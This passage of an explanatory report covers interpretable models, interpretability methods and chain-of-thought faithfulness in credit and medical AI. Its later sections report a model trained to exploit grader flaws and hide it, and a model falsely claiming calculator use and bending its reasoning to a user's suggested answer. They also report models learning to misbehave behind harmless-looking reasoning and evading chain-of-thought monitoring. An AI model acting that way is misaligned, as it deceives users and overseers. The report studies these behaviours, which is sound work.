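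The COVID-19 audit provides a stronger reply, because DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. Their networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between people with and without COVID-19 in both the first dataset and the Spanish one. A model can therefore pass a test on outside data partly for the wrong reasons, and fail later when a hospital changes its routine. An audit with explanations can reveal this risk before the failure happens, when validation cannot yet measure it.

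This reply defends explanations as a tool for people who examine models, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues mainly object to using them to guide decisions about individual patients. Later trials have mostly supported that objection. Requiring every X-ray network to display a heat map would probably do little for safety and could give doctors a reason to check less.

The methods in this section therefore best serve validators and developers, who can examine thousands of images, alter the suspicious features, and discard an explanation that proves wrong. A radiologist has a few minutes to assess one patient and can rarely rerun the model with part of the image changed. If patients are as easily convinced as the lay people in Xu's experiment, they are in the weakest position. But doctors can benefit from an audit that someone else has done. A dermatologist who reads in the instructions that a network's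 output depends on the tint of the photograph can take another picture in better light, which a heat map would not have led them to do.

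## Can a deep network be built to be understood from the start?

The alternative to post hoc explanation is to restrict the network before training so that people can read the reasons for its outputs from its structure. On tables of named inputs, such as loan files, this usually loses little accuracy. The loss can be larger on images and raw bank transactions, and some lenders now run deep networks on such transactions.

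### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for restricting models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be an equivalent model, making the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for one person in ten, nobody can tell whether to trust it for a particular person.

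Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables with meaningful columns. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

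In a similar example from lending, the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data. The proposed reason is that limited data usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. This theory is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate simple model for any particular problem.

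Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A bank could adopt the weaker rule easily, since benchmarking already counts as evidence under the American guidance of April 2026.

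Some objections are commercial. A company that sells individual predictions could lose its profits if customers could read the model, and Rudin thinks only policy can solve this. Interpretable models also take more computation and expert time to build. Rudin replies that a flawed model costs more in a high-stakes decision, but this argument is more persuasive for a national lender than for a small one.

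The more serious objection is that, although Rudin had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, most of the examples use tabular data. Rudin's main answer for images is a prototype network, which compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a sparrow by matching its head and throat to those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, but similarity can be as vague an explanation as a heat map. A doctor who learns that the network rates two patches of lung as similar still has to guess in what respect.

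### A network that can't reward a missed payment

A monotonic network limits the direction in which increasing an input can move the output. For example, more missed payments can raise the estimated risk or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

The two-unit model from the first section happens to have this property. Its units are A = max(0, income − 2 × debt + 2) and B = max(0, debt − income), and the score is 2A − 3B. Multiplying the weights along each route from debt to the score gives −2 × 2 = −4 through A and 1 × −3 = −3 through B. Both products are negative, and a unit's output never falls when its input rises, so more debt can never raise the score. For income the products are 2 and 3, so more income can never lower the score.

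In a larger network, developers can enforce the direction of an input's effect during training, for example by using the squares of trainable numbers as weights so that no weight is negative. This constraint rules out the worst case in the impossibility theorem for SHAP.

Monotonicity doesn't determine which factor mattered most, though. An established procedure called "points below maximum" starts with the best possible value of every input and measures how far the score drops when each is replaced by the applicant's value. Suppose the best values are £100,000 of income and no debt, which score 24. Using the refused applicant's £30,000 of income lowers the score by 14 points, and using their £40,000 of debt lowers it by 16, so debt ranks first. But B is zero throughout this calculation, and the applicant's actual score of −3 came entirely from B, so this reasonable-looking ranking describes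 a part of the network that contributed nothing to the applicant's score.

The credit bureau Equifax has sold a monotonic network for credit scoring, NeuroDecision, since 2018. Equifax says the network predicts better than logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards, and produces reasons a lender can put in a refusal notice. Its patent describes adjusting the network, for instance by changing its inputs or hidden units, until every input has a monotonic relationship with risk. The patent is evidence that the method is new, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate or satisfies Regulation B.

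Independent evidence is easier to find for the general design than for NeuroDecision itself. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, found that a monotonic network was as accurate as an ordinary one on credit data. A lender would still have to compare NeuroDecision with alternatives on its own applicants. Also, some inputs don't move risk in a single direction. Having no credit cards and having fifteen may both be signs of risk, and a monotonic model can't represent that with the number of cards alone.

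### One curve for each input

Agarwal and colleagues introduced a stricter design in *Neural Additive Models* (2020). It is a generalised additive model in which a separate small network produces the curve for each input:

risk = f₁(card use) + f₂(missed payments) + …

Each small network may contain thousands of weights, but because it has only one input, a graph of its output describes it completely. Suppose the curve for card use gives 10 risk points at 50% of the limit and 30 at 90%, while one missed payment gives 25. A lender that refuses anyone with 50 points or more would refuse an applicant with 90% card use and one missed payment, who has 55. The graphs show how much each factor contributed, and that at 50% card use the applicant would have had 35 points and been approved. As with SHAP, the lender still has to choose a comparison group before it can rank the reasons.

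The design loses accuracy when inputs interact. The card example from the section on explanation methods contains such an interaction, and no sum of two separate curves can reproduce its risk points. If the four groups of applicants are equally large, the closest additive model gives:

| Applicant | Actual risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0 | −10 |
| High card use only | 10 | 20 |
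| Missed payment only | 30 | 40 |
| Both | 80 | 70 |

The lender in that example refused anyone with 40 points or more, so the additive model would wrongly refuse everyone with only a missed payment. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the pair, which people can read as a small table. But twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so a readable model can include only a few of them. And if most of an applicant's points come from a pair, the lender must name both factors or divide the points between them, which is the problem SHAP was meant to solve.

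### Findings first, then a diagnosis

Curves don't help explain a network that reads X-rays, because a graph of the risk from one pixel's brightness would be meaningless. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) proposed a design for such cases. The first part of the network estimates named findings, and the second part can use only those findings to reach a diagnosis.

Suppose an X-ray network estimates the probability of a cloudy patch at 0.8 and of an enlarged heart at 0.1, and calculates

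pneumonia score = 5 × cloudy patch − 3 × enlarged heart

The score is 3.7, and the network flags anything above 2. A radiologist who recognises the patch as a fold of skin can set that finding to 0, which lowers the score to −0.3 and removes the flag without retraining. A heat map would not let the radiologist make this correction.

Koh and colleagues tested this by grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. When they replaced two of the model's estimated findings with radiologists' recorded readings, the typical error fell from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. This simulates doctors making correct changes, but the experiments in the previous section suggest that doctors often don't notice when software is wrong. They are at least trained to check findings like these.

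Hidden information can still pass through the findings, a problem researchers call leakage. Each finding is usually a probability, and its exact value can encode information about something else. Suppose a network gives cloudy patches 0.95 on images from a portable machine and 0.75 on others. The radiologist sees "cloudy patch: present" in both cases, but the image from the portable machine scores a full point higher. The network is therefore using the type of machine, which is not on the list of findings. This can happen when developers train both parts together, because extra information that improves the diagnosis also reduces the training error.

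Developers can reduce leakage by training the parts separately or by passing on only a yes or no for each finding. Either method can lower accuracy if the list of findings is incomplete. Koh and colleagues' networks misclassified 24% of bird photographs with separate training and 20% with joint training. Some of joint training's advantage may have come from leakage, so even when a concept network is highly accurate, it is worth checking whether its findings represent what they are named after.

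### What the restrictions cost

The usual measure for comparing such models is AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter (or sick patient) than to a randomly chosen person without the problem. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Data | Restricted network | Comparison network | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records, predicting a FICO score | 3.49 (additive) | 3.32 | Error, lower is better |
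| Deaths in intensive care | 0.830 (additive) | 0.832 | AUC |
| Arthritis in knee X-rays | 0.42 (concepts) | 0.44 | Error, lower is better |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.947 (concepts) | 0.963 | AUC |
| Melanoma, SIIM-ISIC | 0.736 (concepts) | 0.821 | AUC |

The first two rows are from Agarwal and colleagues, and the third is from Koh and colleagues. The skin results are from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022), which added a layer of dermatological concepts to existing networks. Using concepts did not reduce performance on the knee X-rays, probably because the ten findings cover most of what determines the grade, but it reduced performance substantially on the melanoma images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of that loss, reaching 0.801, by letting some information bypass the concepts, but a dermatologist then sees only part of the basis for the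 prediction.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison on loan data, tested 33 methods on 14 datasets. TabPFN-3, a deep network pretrained on artificial tables, did best, with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting, reached 0.750. Given 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, TabPFN-3 would rank the defaulter as riskier in 14 more pairs than CatBoost would.

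None of the 33 methods was an additive or monotonic network, but the results for logistic regression give some idea of how much predictive performance is lost by using a simple model. In a test on six large data sets, each subsampled to a 15% default rate, its AUC was 0.716, compared with 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for TabPFN-3. That gap is bigger than one would expect from Rudin's argument. With only 750 loan records, the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost almost disappeared (0.673 and 0.677). When Baesens and colleagues cut the default rate to 0.25%, logistic regression scored slightly higher than CatBoost but still lower than TabPFN-3.

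Logistic regression can fit only straight lines unless someone prepares the data carefully, so using it as the benchmark probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. On the FICO scores, a linear model had an error of 4.34. Allowing curves reduced the error to 3.49, which closes more than four fifths of the gap to the unrestricted network. A lender that replaces logistic regression with a black box without trying curves first may be giving up readable reasons for a very small gain in accuracy.

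A network designed to be understood loses little accuracy on tables because people have already done much of the interpretation. Someone chose to record "missed payments in the last year" as a column, and no model can use what that column leaves out. A network that reads pixels, text or single transactions has to construct its own features. Some of these have no names, and a design that allows only named features has to discard them.

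### Transformers that read bank records

The Brazilian digital bank Nubank has published the clearest evidence of this in lending. Its production model used gradient boosting on 291 named inputs. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, which adds a transformer that processes a customer's transactions in sequence. The software converts each transaction into about 14 tokens for its direction, size, date and description. The transformer is first trained to predict the next token in billions of transactions. It then condenses a customer's history into a list of numbers, which a second network combines with the named inputs to predict serious late payment.

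Nubank's best neural network beat gradient boosting by just 0.08% on the named inputs alone. With the raw transactions, the improvement in AUC was 1.25%, about three times what the bank considers enough for a meaningful business result. Almost all the benefit of deep learning therefore came from data that had not been turned into named columns. The bank could also drop 90% of the handmade transaction features that nuFormer had made redundant, with no loss of performance. Dropping them saves work but also removes the most obvious source of reasons to give a customer.

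Braithwaite and colleagues report that the model is used in credit decisions for over 100 million customers, and Nubank is extending it to personal loans, Mexico and Colombia. The digital bank Revolut has built a larger family of models, which Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRAGMA*. The models learned from 24 billion events, including payments, trades and navigation in the app. In offline tests of credit scoring, PRAGMA's AUC was 12.4% higher than an internal baseline's. Revolut doesn't disclose the baseline's accuracy, so the gain can't be compared with Nubank's. Refusal notices that cite navigation data would also be awkward, since few customers would expect the screens they opened to affect a loan.

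Braithwaite and colleagues don't describe how a refused customer would get reasons. Reis addresses a related problem in *Explaining financial models by deleting transactions*, on Nubank's engineering blog. He found SHAP too slow for these networks, while gradient methods gave high importance to the first and last transactions whatever they were. Nubank instead deletes one transaction, reruns the model and records the change in the prediction. The stated purposes are monitoring, debugging and spotting transactions that customers could fake to get a better score.

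For those purposes the method is sensible, and each result correctly describes what the model does without that transaction. It works less well for refusals. If two missed rent payments would each have been enough for a refusal, deleting either one changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. Reis acknowledges that the method misses such combinations. A single purchase is also rarely a principal reason. A lender could delete whole groups of transactions, such as all gambling payments, to give reasons people recognise, but someone would have to choose the groups.

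Slope, which lends to small businesses, instead trains its transformer to forecast when each of a business's customers and suppliers will next pay or be paid, and how much (Wu and Huang, 2026, *CADENCE*). The forecasts go into a separate credit model made of boosted trees. In a test on past applications, this would have let Slope approve 18.2% more applicants than its old method of detecting regular payments, at the same loss rate.

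The design resembles a concept bottleneck, because the credit model receives quantities with plain meanings, such as the probability that a revenue stream has stopped. An analyst can check a forecast against the bank account a month later. But the boosted trees still need a method like SHAP to explain their outputs, and how the transformer makes each forecast remains opaque. Wu and Huang also didn't compare their model with one whose transformer could pass on any features, so the loss of accuracy from using readable forecasts is unknown.

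Pretrained table models such as TabPFN-3 keep the named columns, which makes it easier to give reasons for a prediction. Unusually, a bank supplies its past loan records with each new application instead of training the model on them, and the prediction depends on both. A change in those records can therefore change an applicant's score even though the model's weights stay the same. Baesens and colleagues say the bank is still responsible for explaining decisions. They also found that TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 data sets, so a bank would need to correct the model's estimates before using them to calculate capital requirements.

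Another proposal is to have a language model make the credit decision and write the reasons for it. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) presents such a model, which is nearly as accurate as boosted trees. Underwriters and consumers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model for qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. This shows that they found the explanations more plausible, but not whether the model made its decisions for the reasons it wrote.

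### What finance professionals put first

Whether lenders adopt restricted designs depends partly on what their staff value. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. Ease of understanding mainly determined whether colleagues would use the system. Some still ranked it first, and participants said they were willing to give up some accuracy for a model they could explain.

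The sample is small and mostly European, and the researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion, not as statistics. Still, the interviews suggest that it is too simple to describe the problem as a choice between accuracy and explainability. If the law requires reasons, a bank can't give them up for accuracy, though it may settle for reasons that satisfy an auditor but mean little to a customer.

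One participant built a credit model in Asia from unusual inputs, such as app logins and cash machine use, and it helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40%. Business colleagues were used to regression coefficients and couldn't understand the SHAP charts, so the participant sorted the inputs by hand into those that raised the score, those that lowered it and those with a complicated effect. An additive or monotonic network would have provided much of this grouping directly.

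The European Banking Authority's 2023 report ruled out no technique, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital requirements for credit risk. Two participants therefore overstated the regulators' position when they told Evite and colleagues that the Authority and the ECB don't allow neural networks or complex boosting in decision-making. Banks that believe in a ban may stick with simple scorecards and never test the restricted networks, which could be more accurate and still give readable reasons.

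## Can the inner workings of large language models explain their decisions?

A lender that trains its own network can choose a restricted design, but a bank or hospital that uses a large language model usually takes one that another company has already trained without such restrictions. To explain the model's decisions, people can study the computation inside it, an approach called mechanistic interpretability, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers have convincingly traced how a large model produced some answers, including a medical answer. But tracing fails more often than it succeeds, and a chain of thought can misstate what led to the answer.

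The AI company Anthropic publishes much of this research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the opacity of AI systems as a legal obstacle to using them in mortgage assessments.

### From neurons to features

For each token of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds to it without overwriting its contents, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory. Some layers use attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Others, called MLP layers, consist of units like those described in the first section. Researchers in this field call these units neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

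Anthropic (2023) studied a small model with a single layer and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated inputs. This makes the model harder to explain than if each neuron stood for one concept. The leading explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In that case, a concept is a pattern of activity across the layer, which researchers call a feature.

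A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate these patterns. Researchers record a layer's activity x on a great many tokens and train the autoencoder to rebuild each record from a few features in a large dictionary:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in this record. Training makes the following as small as possible:

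Σ (x − x̂)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and name it.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the dictionary has three features, each a pattern of length 1:

| Feature | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | (1, 0) |
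| High blood pressure | (0, 1) |
| Diabetes | (0.6, 0.8) |

If the activity is (3, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild it exactly with 3 units of the pregnancy feature and 4 of the high blood pressure feature, at a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 units of the diabetes feature, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the diabetes feature because the penalty is lower, even if the text was about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure. Such coincidences should be rarer in a layer with thousands of neurons, but researchers still have to test whether the model uses the features.

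Anthropic later scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

### Tracing an answer

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace how features lead to answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. They first build a replacement model that swaps the neurons for 30 million features. These features come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. The replacement uses the original model's attention patterns, which stay fixed. "Error nodes" make up any remaining difference between the two models' activity. Researchers can't interpret these nodes, but can use them to measure how much the features have missed.

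For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributes to later ones:

contribution of A to B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

They remove the nodes and arrows that matter little and group features with related meanings by hand.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so this was only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, the "capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas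 features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done that. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut too.

### A pregnant patient with high blood pressure

The same paper applies the method to medical cases. In the main case, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

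The description didn't mention preeclampsia, yet features that normally respond to that word were active. The graph showed that the patient's pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by her blood pressure, and that the other symptoms contributed less. The preeclampsia features contributed to features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two that were the model's most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

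A heat map or a SHAP list can't provide this. SHAP might have shown that pregnancy and blood pressure counted most, but not that the model had combined them into a diagnosis nobody had mentioned. A doctor can assess a diagnosis much more easily than a ranking of words.

The results for three other patients were more mixed:

| Patient | Symptom the model asked about | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
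| Sudden severe headache at the gym | Neck stiffness | Headache led to bleeding around the brain, which led to the answer; meningitis features were also active, though meningitis was unlikely |
| Severe headache, fever and a stiff neck | Rash | The stiff neck led to meningitis, which led to the answer |
| Fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles | Chest pain | Breathlessness and ankles led to heart failure; features for a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart were active too, with only weak input from the symptoms |

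The model also wrote a rationale for the last patient. In it, the model suggested heart failure or another heart problem, listed four conditions that chest pain could indicate, and said that chest pain would raise suspicion of something more acute and potentially life-threatening. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the two diagnoses, or whether the danger had influenced its answer. A doctor who read only the rationale would have had no reason to suspect this uncertainty.

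### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computed. They chose simple medical cases with textbook symptoms, and they warn that the results don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

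Some of the gaps come from the method itself. Because it holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information a token received but not why the model attended to the source of that information. In a credit file, the graph might show that a missed payment affected the score but not why the model attended to that payment among 300 others. In another of the paper's case studies, on why the model makes things up, the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change the answer, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

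The graphs also take experts a long time to read. When the method works, a trained reader can usually understand a graph in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. If the same success rate held for loan refusals, a lender that refused 1,000 people would spend 250 to 500 hours getting satisfying explanations for about 250 of the refusals, and would have none for the rest.

A validator might find this worthwhile for a small sample of cases, especially to look for something hidden. One experiment in the paper resembles this task. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 when the same text was not formatted as a conversation. One of the flaws was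 that the grading system gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such an ending from about 48% to 12%.

The model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, and most of that effect came from routes that bypassed the features for the flaws. A bank might use the same method to look for a feature for ethnicity in a credit model, but that model could also have several routes from ethnicity to a refusal, and a validator who found one could easily miss the others.

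A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 credit models rely on a forbidden factor and a method detects it in a quarter of those. The method flags 5 models and clears the other 95, of which 15 still use the factor. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance that a model uses the factor only from 20% to about 16%. Lindsey and colleagues consider their own method likely to miss important computation.

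### A setback for sparse autoencoders

The features in a graph must first be better than simpler tools at finding what matters. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's inner activity fitted to labelled examples. As a result, the team lowered the priority of its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

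*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, reached a similar conclusion. The autoencoders sometimes beat simple methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. They had also looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, such as the portable-machine mark on an X-ray, but simpler methods proved about as good. A blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how good early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. A company that sells an interpretability tool has less reason to try that hard, so validators should ask what it compared the tool with.

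These results mostly concern detecting something people already have labels for. If a validator wants to know whether a model's inner activity contains an applicant's sex, a probe takes less work and is probably better. But a probe can't suggest factors nobody thought to look for, and Lindsey and colleagues expect coming up with the right hypothesis to be the hardest part of the work. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To find out, the validator has to change the activity or the application and see whether the decision changes.

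### The return to neurons

Several groups have since argued that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from ordinary neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. On a grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. The team also retraced the model's steps from a city to its state's capital without using a replacement model.

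Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". In Anthropic's 2023 study, the median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but this large change partly reflects better tools and a different standard. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

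Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many of them, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

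A description can be a reasonable guide to what a neuron does but a poor predictor of when it will be active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. If a neuron were active in one passage in 1,000, and the error rate were the same for active and inactive passages, the model would correctly flag 95 passages out of 100,000 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

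The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle to explaining a decision. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by pseudonymous researchers, repeats this kind of test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in error within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

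Both sides may be right, because a person could understand any one of those 286,000 neurons and still not understand what they do together. The grammar result gives some hope that only a small group of neurons matters for a particular behaviour. A bank would have to test its own model to find out whether a loan decision also depends on a small group or on many neurons across the model.

Readable neurons would also help with medical images. Grad-CAM builds its heat map from feature maps whose meaning the radiologist doesn't know. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image network, with ordinary improvements to its design, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. If the same were true of a chest X-ray network, its maker could say whether the highlighted region matched "cloudy tissue" or "monitor wire". The maker would first have to show that the neurons are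 this easy to interpret on X-rays, with radiologists naming what they see.

A different approach is to train a language model that makes its concepts explicit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) inserts a layer of concepts before the output, much like the concept bottleneck in the previous section. Every output score is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. But the design has many more unknown concepts than known ones. If a lender's model gave "refuse" a score of 8, with 2 points from known concepts, 5 from unknown ones and 1 from the remainder, the lender could attribute only a quarter of the score to known concepts. The sum also doesn't explain how the rest of the network determined which concepts were present.

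### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

A chain of thought is much easier to read than an attribution graph. It can also influence the answer, because the model generates its answer from text that includes this reasoning. However, the written steps may not be the ones that determined the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation in three short calculations. In one, the model wrote that it had used the square root of 64 to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph of its computation showed that it had. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers couldn't rule out one that their method had missed.

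In the third case, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this figure by working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match it. In the square root problem, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

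A bank could easily create the same situation by including a loan officer's note that "this one looks like a decline" in the file. The model might then write a paragraph about debt and income that supports a refusal. The test with different suggestions needs only the model's outputs. A validator can run the same files with a favourable note, an unfavourable note and no note, and count how often the decision and the stated reasons change.

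Reasoning can be wrong even when nobody has suggested an answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checks models' written solutions to school mathematics problems step by step. The models often reached the correct answer through invalid steps, and did so more often on harder problems. The paper also cites an earlier finding that when developers penalised a model for bad reasoning during training, it learned to misbehave while writing reasoning that looked harmless. Similarly, a lender that trains a model to write reasons its compliance department likes might improve the wording without improving the decisions.

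Chains of thought are still informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that an observer who reads a model's reasoning detects particular kinds of behaviour far better than one who sees only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning improves detection. But the reasoning can contain useful clues without being a complete or faithful account of how the model reached its decision. The highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's example similarly helped users without describing how the program worked.

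Written reasoning is most likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach an answer. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, so their written working usually shows how they did it, but they could write anything for 6 × 7 because they already know the answer. Similarly, a language model that can work out more without writing needs to show less of its reasoning in text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability grows as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and that some design changes also increase it. Later training can also make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but expect the abilities to make more capable models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

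Other evidence supports this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results from several sources that show a strong correlation between how well a model predicts text and how much it can do without writing out its reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Deciding on a loan from twenty named figures is probably easy for such models even without written reasoning.

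Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models to put as much information as possible about their output into their reasoning. This largely restored reasoning that earlier training had made less informative, and it also improved models without that damage. The method rewards reasoning from which someone could predict the output, which is valuable. But a refusal notice has to name the factors that caused the decision, and reasoning can make a refusal perfectly predictable without naming them.

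Customers may not see a model's reasoning at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic offers both full and summarised reasoning, but some of its models omit the reasoning by default. A bank that files a summary as its explanation is filing a model's description of reasoning that may itself not reflect how the decision was made.

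### What each recipient could use today

A refused applicant can't use an attribution graph, and a lender shouldn't give a chain of thought as the reason for a refusal without further checks. American and European law both require the reasons to be accurate, and fluent writing is no evidence that they are. Suppose low income is the reason in the chain of thought. The lender can treat that as a hypothesis and run the file 20 times as submitted and 20 times with a higher income, since the model's answers vary. If refusals fall from 19 to 2, income clearly mattered. If they fall only to 18, the lender should not send that reason.

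A clinician can treat a model's written reasoning like an argument from a colleague whose reliability is uncertain. If a model suggests asking a pregnant patient about her eyesight and writes that her blood pressure of 162/98 may indicate preeclampsia, a doctor can check that claim against the chart and the guidelines, whether or not it is why the model made the suggestion. Written reasoning therefore helps meet the FDA's exemption if "basis" means the medical grounds for a recommendation, but not under the stricter reading, in which it means what led the software to the recommendation. Doctors must also do the checking, and in the trials described earlier, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were no better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses.

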